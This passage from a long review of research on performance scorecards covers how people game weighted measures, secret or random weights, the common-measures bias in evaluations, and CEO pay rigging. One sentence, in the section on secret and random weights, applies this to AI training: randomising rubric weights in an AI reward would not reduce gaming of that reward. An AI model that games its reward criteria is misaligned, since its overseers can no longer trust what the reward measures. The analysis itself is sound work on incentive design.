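In Kaplan and Norton's version, the manager must pass every threshold to earn any bonus, so the reward for effort on one measure depends on his chances on the others. If there are five critical measures and he has an independent 80% chance of passing each, his chance of a bonus is 0.8⁵, or about a third. If his chance on one measure falls to 5%, the reward for a little more effort on each of the other four falls to a sixteenth of what it was, because he will probably lose the bonus anyway. He can give up for the year, or he can concentrate on the failing measure, whether by improving it honestly or by gaming it. The rule was meant to protect balance, but early in a bad year it may remove the incentive to do most of the job.

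Firms seem to use few targets. Matějka and Ray surveyed 1,217 companies and business units through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants in 2011 and 2013. Of these, 55% had one performance target in their annual bonus plan, 26% had two and 19% had three or more. Managers considered the financial targets significantly harder to reach than the non-financial ones. The survey covered the design of the plans but not managers' responses, so it doesn't show how much their effort bunches at a cut-off.

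### Jensen's objection

The managers with 90 and 30 and with 60 and 60 also illustrate an objection that Michael Jensen raised in a 2001 article on what firms should maximise. The first manager is as good as the second by the mean, slightly worse by the geometric mean and half as good by the minimum. A scorecard that reports both measures without a rule for combining them doesn't state how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Jensen argued that nobody can maximise several things at once unless someone has stated the trade-offs between them. A manager with a dozen measures and no stated trade-offs has no objective, and he is harder to hold to account because he can defend almost any decision by pointing to the measure it improved. Jensen wanted firms to have a single objective, their long-run market value, and to use other measures to understand how to increase it.

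Supporters of the scorecard can reply that it was meant to inform managers, not to score them, much as a pilot reads airspeed and altitude without adding them together. Kaplan and Norton's chain of cause and effect also ends in a financial result, so their design has an ultimate objective, which the other measures are there to explain and predict.

That is a good reply for a manager reading his own scorecard, and Jensen largely accepted it. It doesn't help once someone uses the scorecard to set pay or ratings, because a superior who prefers one manager to another has made a trade-off, even if he couldn't put a number on it. Budde's optimal weights are the exchange rates between measures that Jensen found missing, but Budde's model can calculate them only because it assumes that the firm knows the value of each activity.

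### Cutting the weight on a measure that people can fake

Weights also affect how much people fake. For example, a borrower can lower her credit utilisation rate, the share of her available credit that she uses, by spreading the same spending over more cards. Ball (2019) points out in *Scoring Strategic Agents* that this improves her credit score without making her any less likely to default. The more the score depends on utilisation, the stronger her incentive to do this.

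The simplest analysis is by Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A decision-maker, say a lender, wants to match a decision *y* to some true characteristic *η* of a person, such as her creditworthiness. The lender observes only a figure *x* and uses the linear rule *y* = *βx* + *β₀*. The person responds by inflating the figure to

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *γ* is her ability or willingness to game and *m* measures how easy the figure is to manipulate. Gaming rises in proportion to the weight *β*.

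Gaming does no harm to accuracy if everybody does it equally. If every applicant inflates her figure by ten points, the lender can subtract ten. The trouble comes from differences in *γ*, because the lender can't tell a good borrower who didn't game from a worse one who did. When *m* and the variances of *η* and *γ* are all 1, and the two traits are uncorrelated, the expected squared error with the best *β₀* is

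(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the loss from underusing the real differences between people. The second is the loss from uneven gaming, which grows quickly as the weight increases.

| How the lender sets the weight | Weight *β* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the figure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimises the error, allowing for gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
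| Uses data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 1, which was right before people responded, the lender does no better than if it had ignored the figure. If it notices, it can collect new data, estimate a new weight and repeat until it reaches 0.68, the weight that matches the data people generate in response to it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower still. Because 0.68 makes the best use of the data the lender has, a slightly lower weight loses almost no information. It also reduces gaming, which improves the data, and for a small enough cut this gain exceeds the loss.

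The lower weight is hard to maintain. When the lender uses 0.59, people game less, and a regression on the resulting data gives 0.74. An analyst will then report that the lender is underusing a good predictor. If the lender follows the advice, gaming rises again and the weight drifts back to 0.68. The lost accuracy is modest in this example, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large when the people with the highest true quality tend to be the least inclined to game. In a competitive market, a lender may be unable to hold the weight down, since rivals will use the information it leaves unused.

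Ball extends the analysis to several features and to a separate firm that combines them into a score. The best score gives some features less weight than a statistician would give them after seeing the data, and gives others more so that the score remains right on average. The reader of the score, perhaps a bank, sees only the total. This helps because the bank can't reweight the parts to undo the lower weights.

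Suppose two features are equally accurate before gaming, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much (in standard deviations) as their ability to distort the first. Without gaming, each would have a weight of 1/3. Solving Ball's equations gives a best score with weights of about 0.35 and 0.27. If people were responding to that score, a bank that could see the two features separately would want weights of 0.33 and 0.29, so the score overweights the feature that people distort more evenly and underweights the other. The expected squared error is 0.395 if the bank keeps the original weights, 0.377 if it sees the features and re-estimates its weights until they settle, and 0.376 with the best score. Most of the gain in this case comes from allowing for manipulation at all, and the best score adds very little to that.

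Ball finds that the best score cuts a feature's weight furthest below the feature's after-the-fact predictive value when people differ greatly in how well they can distort the feature, and also when the feature is highly informative. A noisy feature already has a low weight, so people have little reason to distort it. If the bank could commit to a decision rule, instead of only receiving a score, every weight would be even lower. Ball also cites a field experiment in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

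In these models, distortion is gaming that has no value to anyone. A firm that pays its staff on a score usually wants them to raise it by working, and cutting the weight reduces that work along with the cheating. In the earlier example, where cheating could raise the single measure as easily as work could, the firm lost half the work it wanted by cutting the weight.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, propose using hiring to protect a hard-to-measure goal when its weight has to be low. In their model, a manager divides resources between two goals and can see in advance when spending will raise a measure without raising the real outcome. The best contract puts less weight on the poorly measured goal, and a higher weight would only cause more gaming. The firm does better to appoint a manager who cares more about that goal than the firm does. They suggest that this may be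 why companies with strong environmental commitments give their chief executives weak environmental bonuses, a practice critics have called window dressing. This explanation is theoretical, and window dressing would produce the same weak bonuses.

### Secret and random weights

Another proposal is to keep the weights secret. The American magazine *U.S. News* has ranked law schools by a published formula, which in 2013 gave 40% to perceived quality, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to faculty resources. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how schools tried to raise their scores. Some cut the number of full-time students to lift their median test scores, created jobs for their own graduates, and advertised their professors' research heavily to the magazine. Using four components did not prevent any of this.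 Law scholars suggested a vaguer formula, and the magazine indicated that it would stop publishing some details.

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of unpredictable assessment to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. The British researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood also used the example of exams in 2004, when they recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals.

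Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks, one of which takes him *λ* times as much effort per unit as the other. Only he knows which task is harder. The firm wants him to do both, but if it pays equally for both, he does only the easier one. Letting him choose between two contracts, each paying a higher rate for a different task, doesn't solve the problem, because the contract that pays more for a task appeals most to the agent who finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear contracts can get every agent to work on both tasks.

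A lottery can. The firm announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done. On heads it pays *β* per point on the first task and *kβ* on the second, and on tails it does the reverse, where *k* is less than 1. An agent who does only the easier task is now gambling on the coin. If he dislikes risk, he insures himself by doing some of both. With *k* = 0, so that only one task counts, the difference between his efforts on the two tasks is

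ln *λ* / (*rβ*),

where *r* is his risk aversion. Let the harder task cost 20% more and *β* be 1. An agent with *r* = 2 then does 0.26 units of the easier task and 0.17 of the harder. With *r* = 1 the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. If *r* is below about 0.4, he does none of the harder task, and the lottery has achieved nothing except to make his pay more random.

A firm that sets the weights by lottery has to compensate the agent for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some published contract always gets the same total effort with less risk, so a lottery is worthwhile only if a better balance of effort between tasks is worth more than the extra pay. Published weights are better if the firm already knows which task the agent finds harder, because it can then pay more for that task. They are also better if the agent is too tolerant of risk for the lottery to change his behaviour, or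 if the firm cares too little about balance to outweigh his preference for one task. The lottery beats every published linear contract when the agent has a hidden but weak preference between the tasks and the firm needs both done, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise.

All of this assumes that the firm uses linear formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a published non-linear formula could always do at least as well as the lottery. It would pay the agent a guaranteed amount that he values as much as the lottery, saving the firm the cost of the risk. Such a formula penalises uneven results, much as the geometric mean does. They defend the lottery as simpler to explain, which seems right for their exact formula but less so for a geometric mean.

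In Ball's model, an agent who doesn't mind risk responds only to the average weight, so random weights leave his gaming unchanged and make the decisions less accurate. This is a reason for caution about randomising the weights in an AI reward, for example by dropping rubric criteria at random, if training simply maximises the expected reward.

People can learn weights that are secret but fixed, unlike weights drawn by lottery. A school that has watched the ranking for ten years, or hired someone who worked on it, knows more about the weights than one that has not. Ball notes that secrecy may make the score more accurate if it reduces everyone's return from gaming by the same amount, but may make it less accurate if people form different beliefs about the formula. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, unequal knowledge adds to the differences in gaming that the decision-maker can't correct for. Hiding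 the weights also doesn't help against a trick that raises every measure equally, because the gain is the same whatever the weights are, as long as they add up to the same total.

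## Do evaluators use all the measures they are given?

A published formula or a lottery sets the weights by rule. When a superior instead rates people on her overall impression of a scorecard, each measure counts only as much as it affects that impression. Kaplan and Norton's case for the scorecard assumed that a manager would look at all the important measures together. Psychologists had already found a reason to doubt this in the 1970s.

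### Comparing two students

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students on their likely college grades. Each student had one score on a dimension they shared, such as English skills, and one on a dimension that only that student had, such as quantitative aptitude for student A and the need to achieve success for student B. Over five experiments, people gave a dimension more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did.

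Suppose student A has 60 for English and 80 for quantitative aptitude, and student B has 70 for English and 65 for the need to achieve. Comparing them on English takes one subtraction, and B is ahead by 10. To compare the other two scores, a judge first has to decide what each is worth in college grades. Slovic and MacPhillamy thought people relied on the shared measure because it made the comparison easier.

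Slovic and MacPhillamy tried to reduce the effect by cautioning people against overweighting the shared dimension, and by telling them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy. Neither approach reduced it. The effect appeared whether or not the dimensions had equal averages and spreads, so differences of scale don't explain it. Weiler's (2020) doctoral dissertation in accounting, *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, adds that it made no difference whether people saw the two students' scores together or separately.

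Later work on choice suggests that attention is part of the mechanism. In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) used a model to predict how people's attention shifts when the options' values become easier or harder to compare directly, and ran two online experiments with 954 adults. They studied people's preferences rather than their appraisals of others, so their work is relevant to the mechanism but can't show how large a bias to expect in a performance review.

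### Rating two managers at a clothing company

The finding matters for scorecards because Kaplan and Norton wanted each unit to choose measures that suit its own strategy. When a superior compares two units, some measures will be *common* to both scorecards and others will be *unique* to one. If people compare units as they compare students, they will neglect the measures that make a scorecard specific to its unit.

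In *The Balanced Scorecard: Judgmental Effects of Common and Unique Performance Measures* (2000), Lipe and Salterio tested this by asking 58 MBA students to rate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. RadWear ran shops for urban teenagers and planned to grow by opening more of them and stocking more brands. WorkWear sold business uniforms through visits to clients and was adding a catalogue. Each manager's scorecard had 16 measures, each with a target and an actual result. There were four measures in each of Kaplan and Norton's perspectives, two common to both divisions and two unique to the manager's own division.

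Both scorecards included return on sales, sales growth, repeat sales, customer satisfaction, returns to suppliers, price markdowns, hours of staff training and employee suggestions. RadWear's own measures included sales from new stores and the number of major brands per store. WorkWear's included catalogue sales, referrals per month and the share of orders it filled within a week.

Lipe and Salterio created four versions of the case by independently varying which division the common measures favoured and which division the unique measures favoured. Each student saw one version and rated both managers. Students who used the whole scorecard would have given ratings that varied with both kinds of measure.

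According to Taylor's (2004) summary of the article, the students judged a division more favourably when its common measures were good, but good results on its unique measures had no similar effect. Lipe and Salterio had expected this even though the students rated each manager separately rather than choosing between them. Later researchers called the pattern the *common-measures bias*.

With 58 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the unique measures, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that evaluators gave them zero weight. The difference between a small weight and none matters a lot for gaming.

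Lipe and Salterio argued that if superiors disregard unique measures when they judge past performance, managers are also likely to disregard them when they make decisions. They added that unique measures tend to be leading indicators and common ones lagging, so superiors who rely on the common ones rely mostly on lagging indicators, the habit that Kaplan and Norton designed the scorecard to correct.

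Weiler found the same pattern two decades later, using 108 undergraduates and two versions of an updated case. WorkWear beat its targets by 8% on one set of eight measures, while RadWear beat its targets by 2%. Both divisions beat their targets by 2% on all the other measures. When the 8% results were on the common measures, the students rated WorkWear's manager about 5 points higher than RadWear's on a 100-point scale in both versions. When the 8% results were on the unique measures, the gap was about zero in one version and 1 point in the other. The 5-point gaps were significant only at the 10% level within each version, so this is modest support for the bias.

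### A larger signal

Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, suspected that the performance differences in Lipe and Salterio's materials were too small for people to notice. In the original materials, every result beat its target, by about 6.5% in the weaker condition and 10.6% in the stronger. WorkWear's target for referrals was 120 a month, so the two conditions differed by about five referrals, roughly 128 against 133. A reader who has never run a uniform business can't tell whether those five referrals matter. The gaps on the common measures were just as small, but readers could compare those results with the other division's.

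They therefore reused the case with results 20% above or below target, which for referrals means 144 or 96. Their participants were 24 MBA students and 16 final-year accounting students, and 38 of the 40 gave usable answers. The table shows the average ratings for the two managers combined.

| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common measures above target** | 91.0 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
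| **Common measures below target** | 75.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| **Average** | 83.0 | 69.5 | 76.3 |

Good results on the unique measures raised the average rating from 69.5 to 83.0 (*p* = 0.004), and good results on the common measures raised it from 71.9 to 80.6 (*p* = 0.056). Gagne and colleagues concluded that evaluators do use unique measures and that this refutes Lipe and Salterio's claim.

The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second. The reported statistics give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 22 points for the effect of the unique measures, so the participants were almost certainly paying attention to them. The interval for the common measures is roughly 0 to 18 points. The two intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show which kind of measure counted for more.

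The design also differs from the original in a way that Gagne and colleagues don't list among their changes. In their version, the two managers always had the same results. If RadWear was 20% above target on the common measures, so was WorkWear, and both scorecards showed the same return on sales. Shared measures are attractive because they let evaluators compare managers, but here the comparison gave no reason to prefer either one. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice when half the measures on a scorecard miss their targets by a fifth, rather than which measures they rely on when two subordinates differ.

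Preparation may also have played a part. Before the task, the participants had read Kaplan and Norton's 1992 article, discussed it and practised building a scorecard. Weiler reports that in an earlier experiment by Dilla and Steinbart (2005), people who had learned about scorecards in two class sessions also used both common and unique measures, but that experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

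The ratings in the table suggest a different rule of thumb, which is to reward managers mainly for beating every target. A manager who missed every target got 68.8. Beating only the common targets added 1.4 points and beating only the unique ones added 6.2, but beating all of them added 22.2. This would fit the prediction by Gagne and colleagues that people might judge managers by whether they "made the numbers". But with nine or ten people in each cell, the extra gain from beating both sets together could be chance (*p* = 0.103).

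Another of Weiler's experiments suggests that signal size isn't the whole explanation. He gave the same case, with the same 8% and 2% results, to 80 people recruited online. They rated WorkWear's manager 5 to 6 points higher than RadWear's whether the better results were on the common or the unique measures, so they showed no sign of the bias. The signal was as small as the undergraduates' had been, but 73 of the 80 had studied something other than business.

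Weiler suggests that the bias may be a preference for familiar measures. A business student has seen return on sales and customer satisfaction in class, but probably not a database certification rate. When he asked the undergraduates how much each measure had mattered to them, they ranked common measures above unique ones in the financial and customer perspectives, but not in the other two. The clothing case can't separate familiarity from ease of comparison, because the same eight measures are common for every participant. Slovic and MacPhillamy could separate them, because they compared the weight participants gave a dimension when it was shared with the weight they gave it when it was not. Participants still gave it more weight when it was shared. Both explanations probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does in appraisals.

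### What weakens the bias

Humphreys's review chapter, *The balanced scorecard framework as a key performance measurement innovation* (2024), describes a substantial body of research since 2000 on how people make judgments with scorecards. Much of the work on the common-measures bias has looked for ways to reduce it, and each remedy implies a different cause.

An evaluator may ignore a unique measure because she doesn't know why it is there. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004), in *The Balanced Scorecard: Judgmental Effects of Performance Measures Linked to Strategy*, distinguished measures that follow from a unit's strategy from those that don't. Sales from new stores, for example, follow from RadWear's plan to grow by opening shops. Their participants gave more weight to the linked measures only when they had detailed information about the units' strategies. They then relied on linked measures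 more than on common ones, but without that information they relied more on common ones. Overall, they relied more on common measures than on unique ones, as Lipe and Salterio's students had.

Humphreys and Trotman (2011), in *The Balanced Scorecard: The Effect of Strategy Information on Performance Evaluation Judgments*, ran two experiments to find out what eliminates the bias. It persisted when they explained the strategy but linked only some of the measures to it, and when they linked every measure to the strategy but participants didn't know what the strategy was. It disappeared when participants knew the strategy and every measure was linked to it.

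That condition is hard to meet. In *An examination of the effect of positive and negative performance*, Steven Kaplan, Petersen and Samuels note that many firms' scorecards mix measures that follow from the strategy with measures that don't. (Steven Kaplan and Robert Kaplan are different accounting researchers.) They also note that the managers in the experiment by Banker and colleagues always beat their targets, the same limitation that Gagne and colleagues saw in the clothing case. An evaluator may treat a clearly bad result on a unique measure quite differently from one that is slightly less good.

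Another possible cause is that evaluators don't try hard enough or don't trust the figures. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) tested a remedy for each in *The Balanced Scorecard: The Effects of Assurance and Process Accountability on Managerial Judgment*. To increase effort, they required some participants to justify their evaluations to a superior, which they call *process accountability*. To increase trust, they gave some participants an independent third party's report on the quality of the scorecard's measures. They found that each remedy increased the use of unique measures.

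Having to justify her ratings seems to make an evaluator pay more attention to the unique measures. This is a little surprising, because Weiler reports that Markman and Medin (1995) found that people who justify a choice between products tend to cite the features they can compare directly. An evaluator who has to defend her ratings might therefore be expected to rely on the common measures. The result for the outside report matters more for gaming, since it suggests that evaluators neglected the unique measures partly because they doubted the figures were sound.

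A more mechanical approach is to replace most of the evaluator's judgment with a composite score. Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004), as Weiler describes their experiment, had participants score each of the 16 measures separately, added up the scores by rule, and let participants adjust the total if they disagreed with it. This reduced the bias. But somebody has to set the weights in advance, which brings back the opportunities for gaming that come with stated weights and normalisation. Evaluators could also bring back their old weights when they adjust the total.

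Researchers have also tried feedback. Slovic and MacPhillamy found that telling people the right answers had no effect. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard: the effects of feedback on performance evaluation*, used "task property feedback", which tells evaluators about the task itself. In this case it told them that using all the measures was important. They found the usual bias and report that the feedback overcame it. Weiler describes a similar result from Krumwiede and colleagues (2013), who told participants after each round which measures had been leading indicators of later performance. This reduced the bias, which was already smaller among people with a lot of experience supervising others. The feedback that worked came closer to telling people which measures they should have looked at than simply telling them an answer was wrong would have.

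Layout also matters. *Financial versus non-financial information* (Cardinaels and van Veen-Dirks, 2010) reports an experiment in which plus, minus and equals signs showed whether each result was above, below or on target. With these signs, evaluators who saw the measures grouped into the four perspectives gave more weight to any perspective in which the managers differed than evaluators who saw an unsorted list. A scorecard with traffic lights, like the plumbing distributor's, gives readers much the same cue, although the distributor used a formula and didn't need the cue.

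Training would be the easiest remedy for firms to buy, but the controlled evidence for it is poor. After his undergraduates had rated the managers, Weiler showed half of them a three-minute film on the balanced scorecard, which stressed the value of looking at all the measures, and the other half a film on using semicolons. Everyone then rated the same managers again from the same figures. The students who had watched the scorecard film said they now gave more importance to several kinds of non-financial measure, but the training had no significant effect on their ratings. Only the weight they put on a financial measure predicted how the ratings changed. Weiler's online participants took a longer course with slides, an exercise and a quiz. It also changed what they said about the measures but not their ratings, though this group had shown no bias to correct.

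Managers surveyed after such a course may therefore say they now consider the whole scorecard, even if the course has not changed their ratings. To learn which measures affect the ratings, a company would have to compare the ratings with the results on each measure.

Nearly all of these studies used students or online participants who read briefly about an invented company and had nothing at stake. Most remedies have been tested in only one or two experiments, and too few experiments have tested several at once to rank them. Supervisors in real firms know their subordinates, and when they choose the weights themselves, they may have motives the participants lacked, such as favouritism or a wish to avoid an argument.

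### The scorecard that managers respond to

If a manager's superior ignores the unique measures on a 16-measure scorecard, only eight measures affect the manager's evaluation, and he gains nothing from effort that shows up only on the other eight. In Budde's terms, those eight have a weight of zero, whatever the designer intended.

This could undermine a strategy like RadWear's, which was to grow by opening shops. Suppose a new shop loses money for its first year or two. Opening one would lower the division's return on sales, a common measure, and raise its sales from new stores, a unique one. A manager whose superior looks only at the common measures would get a better evaluation by postponing the shop. The plumbing distributor's profit bonus created the same temptation, but RadWear's manager would face it even with a scorecard that includes the measure meant to prevent it.

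How much the firm loses depends on whether the superior ignores the unique measures or only underweights them. In the earlier example of three equally valuable activities, the firm got two-thirds of the first-best surplus because no measure recorded the third activity. Adding a unique measure of that activity changes nothing if the superior ignores it. If she gives it half its proper weight, the manager does half a unit of the activity and the firm gets eleven-twelfths of the first-best surplus. This recovers three-quarters of the loss, because the first units of a neglected activity take the manager little effort and are valuable to the firm.

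Lipe and Salterio's result, taken literally, describes the bad case. Banker and colleagues' findings are closer to the middle case, since their participants relied less on unique measures but could be brought to use them. Gagne and colleagues found no underweighting when a result was clearly good or clearly bad. Ordinary differences between competent managers are probably closer to the few percentage points in the original experiment, so a manager can let a unique measure slip a little each year without much effect on his rating, but evaluators would notice a collapse.

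These are inferences about managers from experiments on evaluators, and no participant in the clothing case was rated. The incentive fails only if a manager works out which measures his superior attends to, which takes time and colleagues to compare notes with. But this is easier than inferring a magazine's hidden weights, as law schools tried to do, because a manager can ask why his rating went down.

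One advantage of an ignored measure is that nobody has a reason to fake it. A superior who ignores WorkWear's referral figures when she sets ratings can probably trust them as a sign of how the division is doing. The bias removes the incentive to inflate the unique measures, but it also removes the incentive to do the work behind them, so the gaming that remains is mostly neglect of that work.

Formal pay plans can be narrower still. Weiler cites an analysis by Epstein and Roy (2005) of companies on *Fortune*'s list of the most admired. All of them used financial criteria to set the chief executive's pay, while 42% used customer criteria, 13.5% used business processes and 10% used employee development. The sample was not limited to companies with a balanced scorecard, but a division head whose chief executive is paid on profit can reasonably expect his own appraisal to focus on financial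 measures.

### In defence of the common measures

Calling the pattern a bias assumes that unique measures deserve as much weight as common ones. There are two reasons to think they often deserve less.

Common measures give a better comparison between managers. Suppose that sales growth at each division depends on its manager, a season that affects both divisions, and local luck, and that the season and the luck each have a variance of 1. Subtracting one division's growth from the other's cancels out the season and leaves noise with a variance of 2. Two unique measures with the same amount of noise have no season in common, so their difference has a variance of 4. If both comparisons reflect the same difference between the managers, a statistician would give the common comparison twice the weight of the other. Evaluators therefore have some reason to favour common measures, but not to ignore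 unique ones. Participants in the experiments had no information about noise, so they can't have been making this kind of calculation.

Managers also have less room to choose common measures that suit them. In the version of the clothing case that Gagne and colleagues used, head office developed the company's scorecard, and each division then determined its own measures. A manager who helps to pick the measures and targets can pick ones he expects to do well on. One of WorkWear's unique measures is the percentage of its sales managers with an MBA, which the division can raise by hiring different people, whether or not they sell more uniforms. It is sensible for a superior to give that measure little weight. The experiment by Libby and colleagues fits this reading, since people used the unique measures more when someone outside the division had vouched for them in an independent report.

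But being reported by every division doesn't make a measure sound. Hours of training and suggestions per employee are common measures in the clothing case. A manager can raise training hours with a course that teaches nothing, and suggestions by asking each employee for one more before the end of the year. If head office compares divisions on these measures, every division has a reason to pad them, and head office can't detect the padding by comparing divisions that have padded equally.

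## What happens when supervisors choose the weights?

Despite the risk of favouritism, many firms let supervisors decide how much each measure counts or award discretionary bonuses for work that no measure records.

### Why firms leave the weights open

Kaplan and Norton distrusted pay formulas partly because unintended consequences could arise "from the way the targets for the measures are achieved," as quoted by Budde. They proposed discretionary rewards because they expected a superior who discussed the results with a manager to learn how the manager had achieved them. A formula pays a branch the same whether it reaches its sales target by finding new customers or by taking them from a sister branch, but a regional manager who knows the branches can pay differently in the two cases.

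A supervisor who can refuse to pay for gaming can help a lot even if she misses much of it. In the earlier example, where cheating raised the single measure as much as real work did, the firm got half of the first-best surplus. Suppose a supervisor detects half of the cheating and refuses to pay for it. Cheating then earns half as much as work, so the firm can raise the rate of pay from 1/2 to 4/5 per point, and it gets four-fifths of the first-best surplus. A supervisor can also react to a trick she has never seen before, whereas a formula can only deduct for tricks its designer foresaw.

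Firms seem to use discretion where theory suggests they should. Budde cites Gibbs and colleagues (2004), who found that firms use subjective bonuses in departments with complex tasks to offset objective measures that are incomplete, short-term or easy to manipulate. He also cites Hayes and Schaefer (2000), who found evidence that firms use discretionary rewards when observable measures are worse at predicting future returns.

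### The bank that gave supervisors the choice

The best-known field evidence on discretionary weights comes from *Subjectivity and the weighting of performance measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003), which studied the bonus plan of a leading international retail bank, called Global Financial Services in the paper, over several years. According to Budde, the bank had replaced a bonus formula with a system that also included qualitative evaluations. *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2002) dates the development of the bank's earlier system, PIP, to 1993–1995 and the scorecard for its American retail operations to 1996.

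According to Martin, the supervisors used their freedom to ignore some measures on the scorecard, add factors that were not on it, and change the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism in the bonus awards, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

None of these actions is necessarily an abuse. Kaplan and Norton wanted superiors to consider facts outside the scorecard. A supervisor can reasonably ignore a measure that staff have learned to fake, or change the criteria when a branch's business changes. But a branch manager who receives a smaller bonus than his neighbour can't easily tell a sound reason from favouritism, and head office may not be able to either. If he can't predict much about next year's criteria from this year's, he also has less reason to work on any particular measure. He may earn more by spending time pleasing his supervisor. In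 Budde's model, this is like cheating on a measure, because it raises his pay but is worth nothing to the firm.

Ittner and colleagues also found that supervisors gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones. Among the non-financial measures, supervisors did not give more weight to those that better predicted financial results. The second finding is more damaging for the scorecard, because Kaplan and Norton included non-financial measures as early signs of later profit.

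The supervisors also favoured measures with targets over measures without them. Among financial and customer measures, they gave more weight to objective measures than to subjective ones, to external measures than to internal ones, and to measures built from several indicators than to single items. None of these three preferences held for measures of strategy. The study covers only one bank, but its supervisors had real subordinates and real money to distribute, and they, like the students and online participants in other studies, failed to use the scorecard as its designers intended.

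### Why hard figures win

Supervisors may have had a good reason to favour objective measures, since a subjective score can reflect the bias of whoever gave it. Dai, Kuang and Tang (2016) tested whether people favour objective measures even without that reason, in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*. They asked professional employees to act as the human resources director of a medical wholesaler and rate the managers of two distribution centres. One manager did better on two objective measures, such as warehouse use, and the other did better on two measures scored by a vice president, such as handling emergencies. The researchers told the participants that the vice president's scores had been about as accurate and reliable as the company's records, but they still gave the manager with the better objective results a significantly higher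 rating.

In a second experiment, one manager was better at innovation and the other at using capacity. When the innovation measure was subjective, the innovative manager got a significantly lower rating. When participants read that the measure was objective, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Questionnaire answers suggested that participants relied on the objective figures because these made their decisions seem more scientific.

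Dai and colleagues warn that employees may therefore shift their effort towards tasks with objective measures. A firm might add a subjective score for teamwork because it has no other way to measure teamwork. If supervisors then discount that score, letting them choose the weights has weakened the firm's only measure of teamwork.

Supervisors also tend to give employees similar ratings. Dai and colleagues cite Moers (2005), who found that subjective measures led to more lenient and more compressed ratings, and Bol (2011), who found both tendencies stronger when managers had closer relationships with their employees or found information harder to gather. Adding five points to everyone's rating leaves the incentive to work unchanged, but moving every rating halfway towards the average halves it, because an extra point of performance then earns half as much. Compression therefore weakens the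 incentive to game the measures along with the incentive to do good work.

### Weights that follow the results

A chief executive can have more influence over his own evaluation than a branch manager does, because he may have power over the board that sets his pay. Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) argue in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* that some powerful chief executives persuade their boards to put more weight on whichever performance measures turned out better. In the paper's model, chief executives can do this because they know more than the board and because pay contracts lack transparency.

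A board that put all the weight on each manager's better result would be using the *maximum*. Under this extreme rule, the manager in the earlier example who scored 90 and 30 would get 90, and the one who scored 60 on both would get 60.

Suppose an agent has two equally valuable tasks, each with its own measure, and effort costs him half the sum of the squared efforts, as in Budde's model. If he earns 1 per point on the average of the two measures, he does half a unit of each task. If he earns 1 per point on the better measure, he does one unit of one task and none of the other. He therefore has a reason to neglect one task if he expects the board to pay him on the better measure.

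Choosing weights to favor a powerful manager also rewards luck, and more measures make this worse because there are more results to choose from. Suppose a manager does an average job, and chance moves each of his results independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the board always counts his best result, his expected score is 5.6 points above average with two measures, 11.6 with five and 17.7 with sixteen.

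Morse and colleagues tested for a milder version of this, in which some of the weight moves. They examined whether the pay of powerful chief executives in American firms responded to the better of two kinds of performance, accounting returns and stock returns. In simplified form, their statistical model of pay includes the term

*b* × (power × better result),

and a positive *b* means that powerful executives earn more when either measure is good. They estimate that rigging accounts for at least 10% of the sensitivity of pay to performance. If better performance raised an executive's pay by $100,000, at least $10,000 of that would come from rigging.

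Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, disputes this finding because almost all firms change incentive contracts after the fact, whether or not the chief executive is powerful. The term above leaves out that common tendency, so *b* can be positive even if every board shifts weights to the same extent. When Wan added a term for the better result by itself, *b* fell by 55% and was no longer statistically significant. He also found that the results depended on how he adjusted for industry performance and treated extreme values. He adds that newly hired executives often receive large starting packages, which they could not have rigged.

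Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014), in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, reply that Wan scaled the two measures in a way that made accounting returns 14 percentage points higher than stock returns. The same measure therefore usually came out better, but the test relies on changes in which one is better. They also argue that honest revision of contracts can't explain the loss in firm value they found after weights shifted. They accept that their original article could have offered more evidence comparing firms, and present new comparisons that they say strengthen their conclusion.

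Wan's objection to the original test is strong, because without a term for the common tendency the estimate can't isolate the effect of power. The 10% figure is therefore an uncertain measure of what powerful executives extract. His criticism doesn't show that shifting weights is harmless, though, since he reports that the practice is nearly universal. A board might have a good reason to change the weights, for example if a change in accounting rules distorted reported profit. But a board that corrects for bad luck should correct for good luck as often, and sometimes move weight to the measure that turned out worse. If weight only ever moves towards the better result, the changes are hard to explain as honest corrections.

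### What supervisors overlook when the weights are fixed

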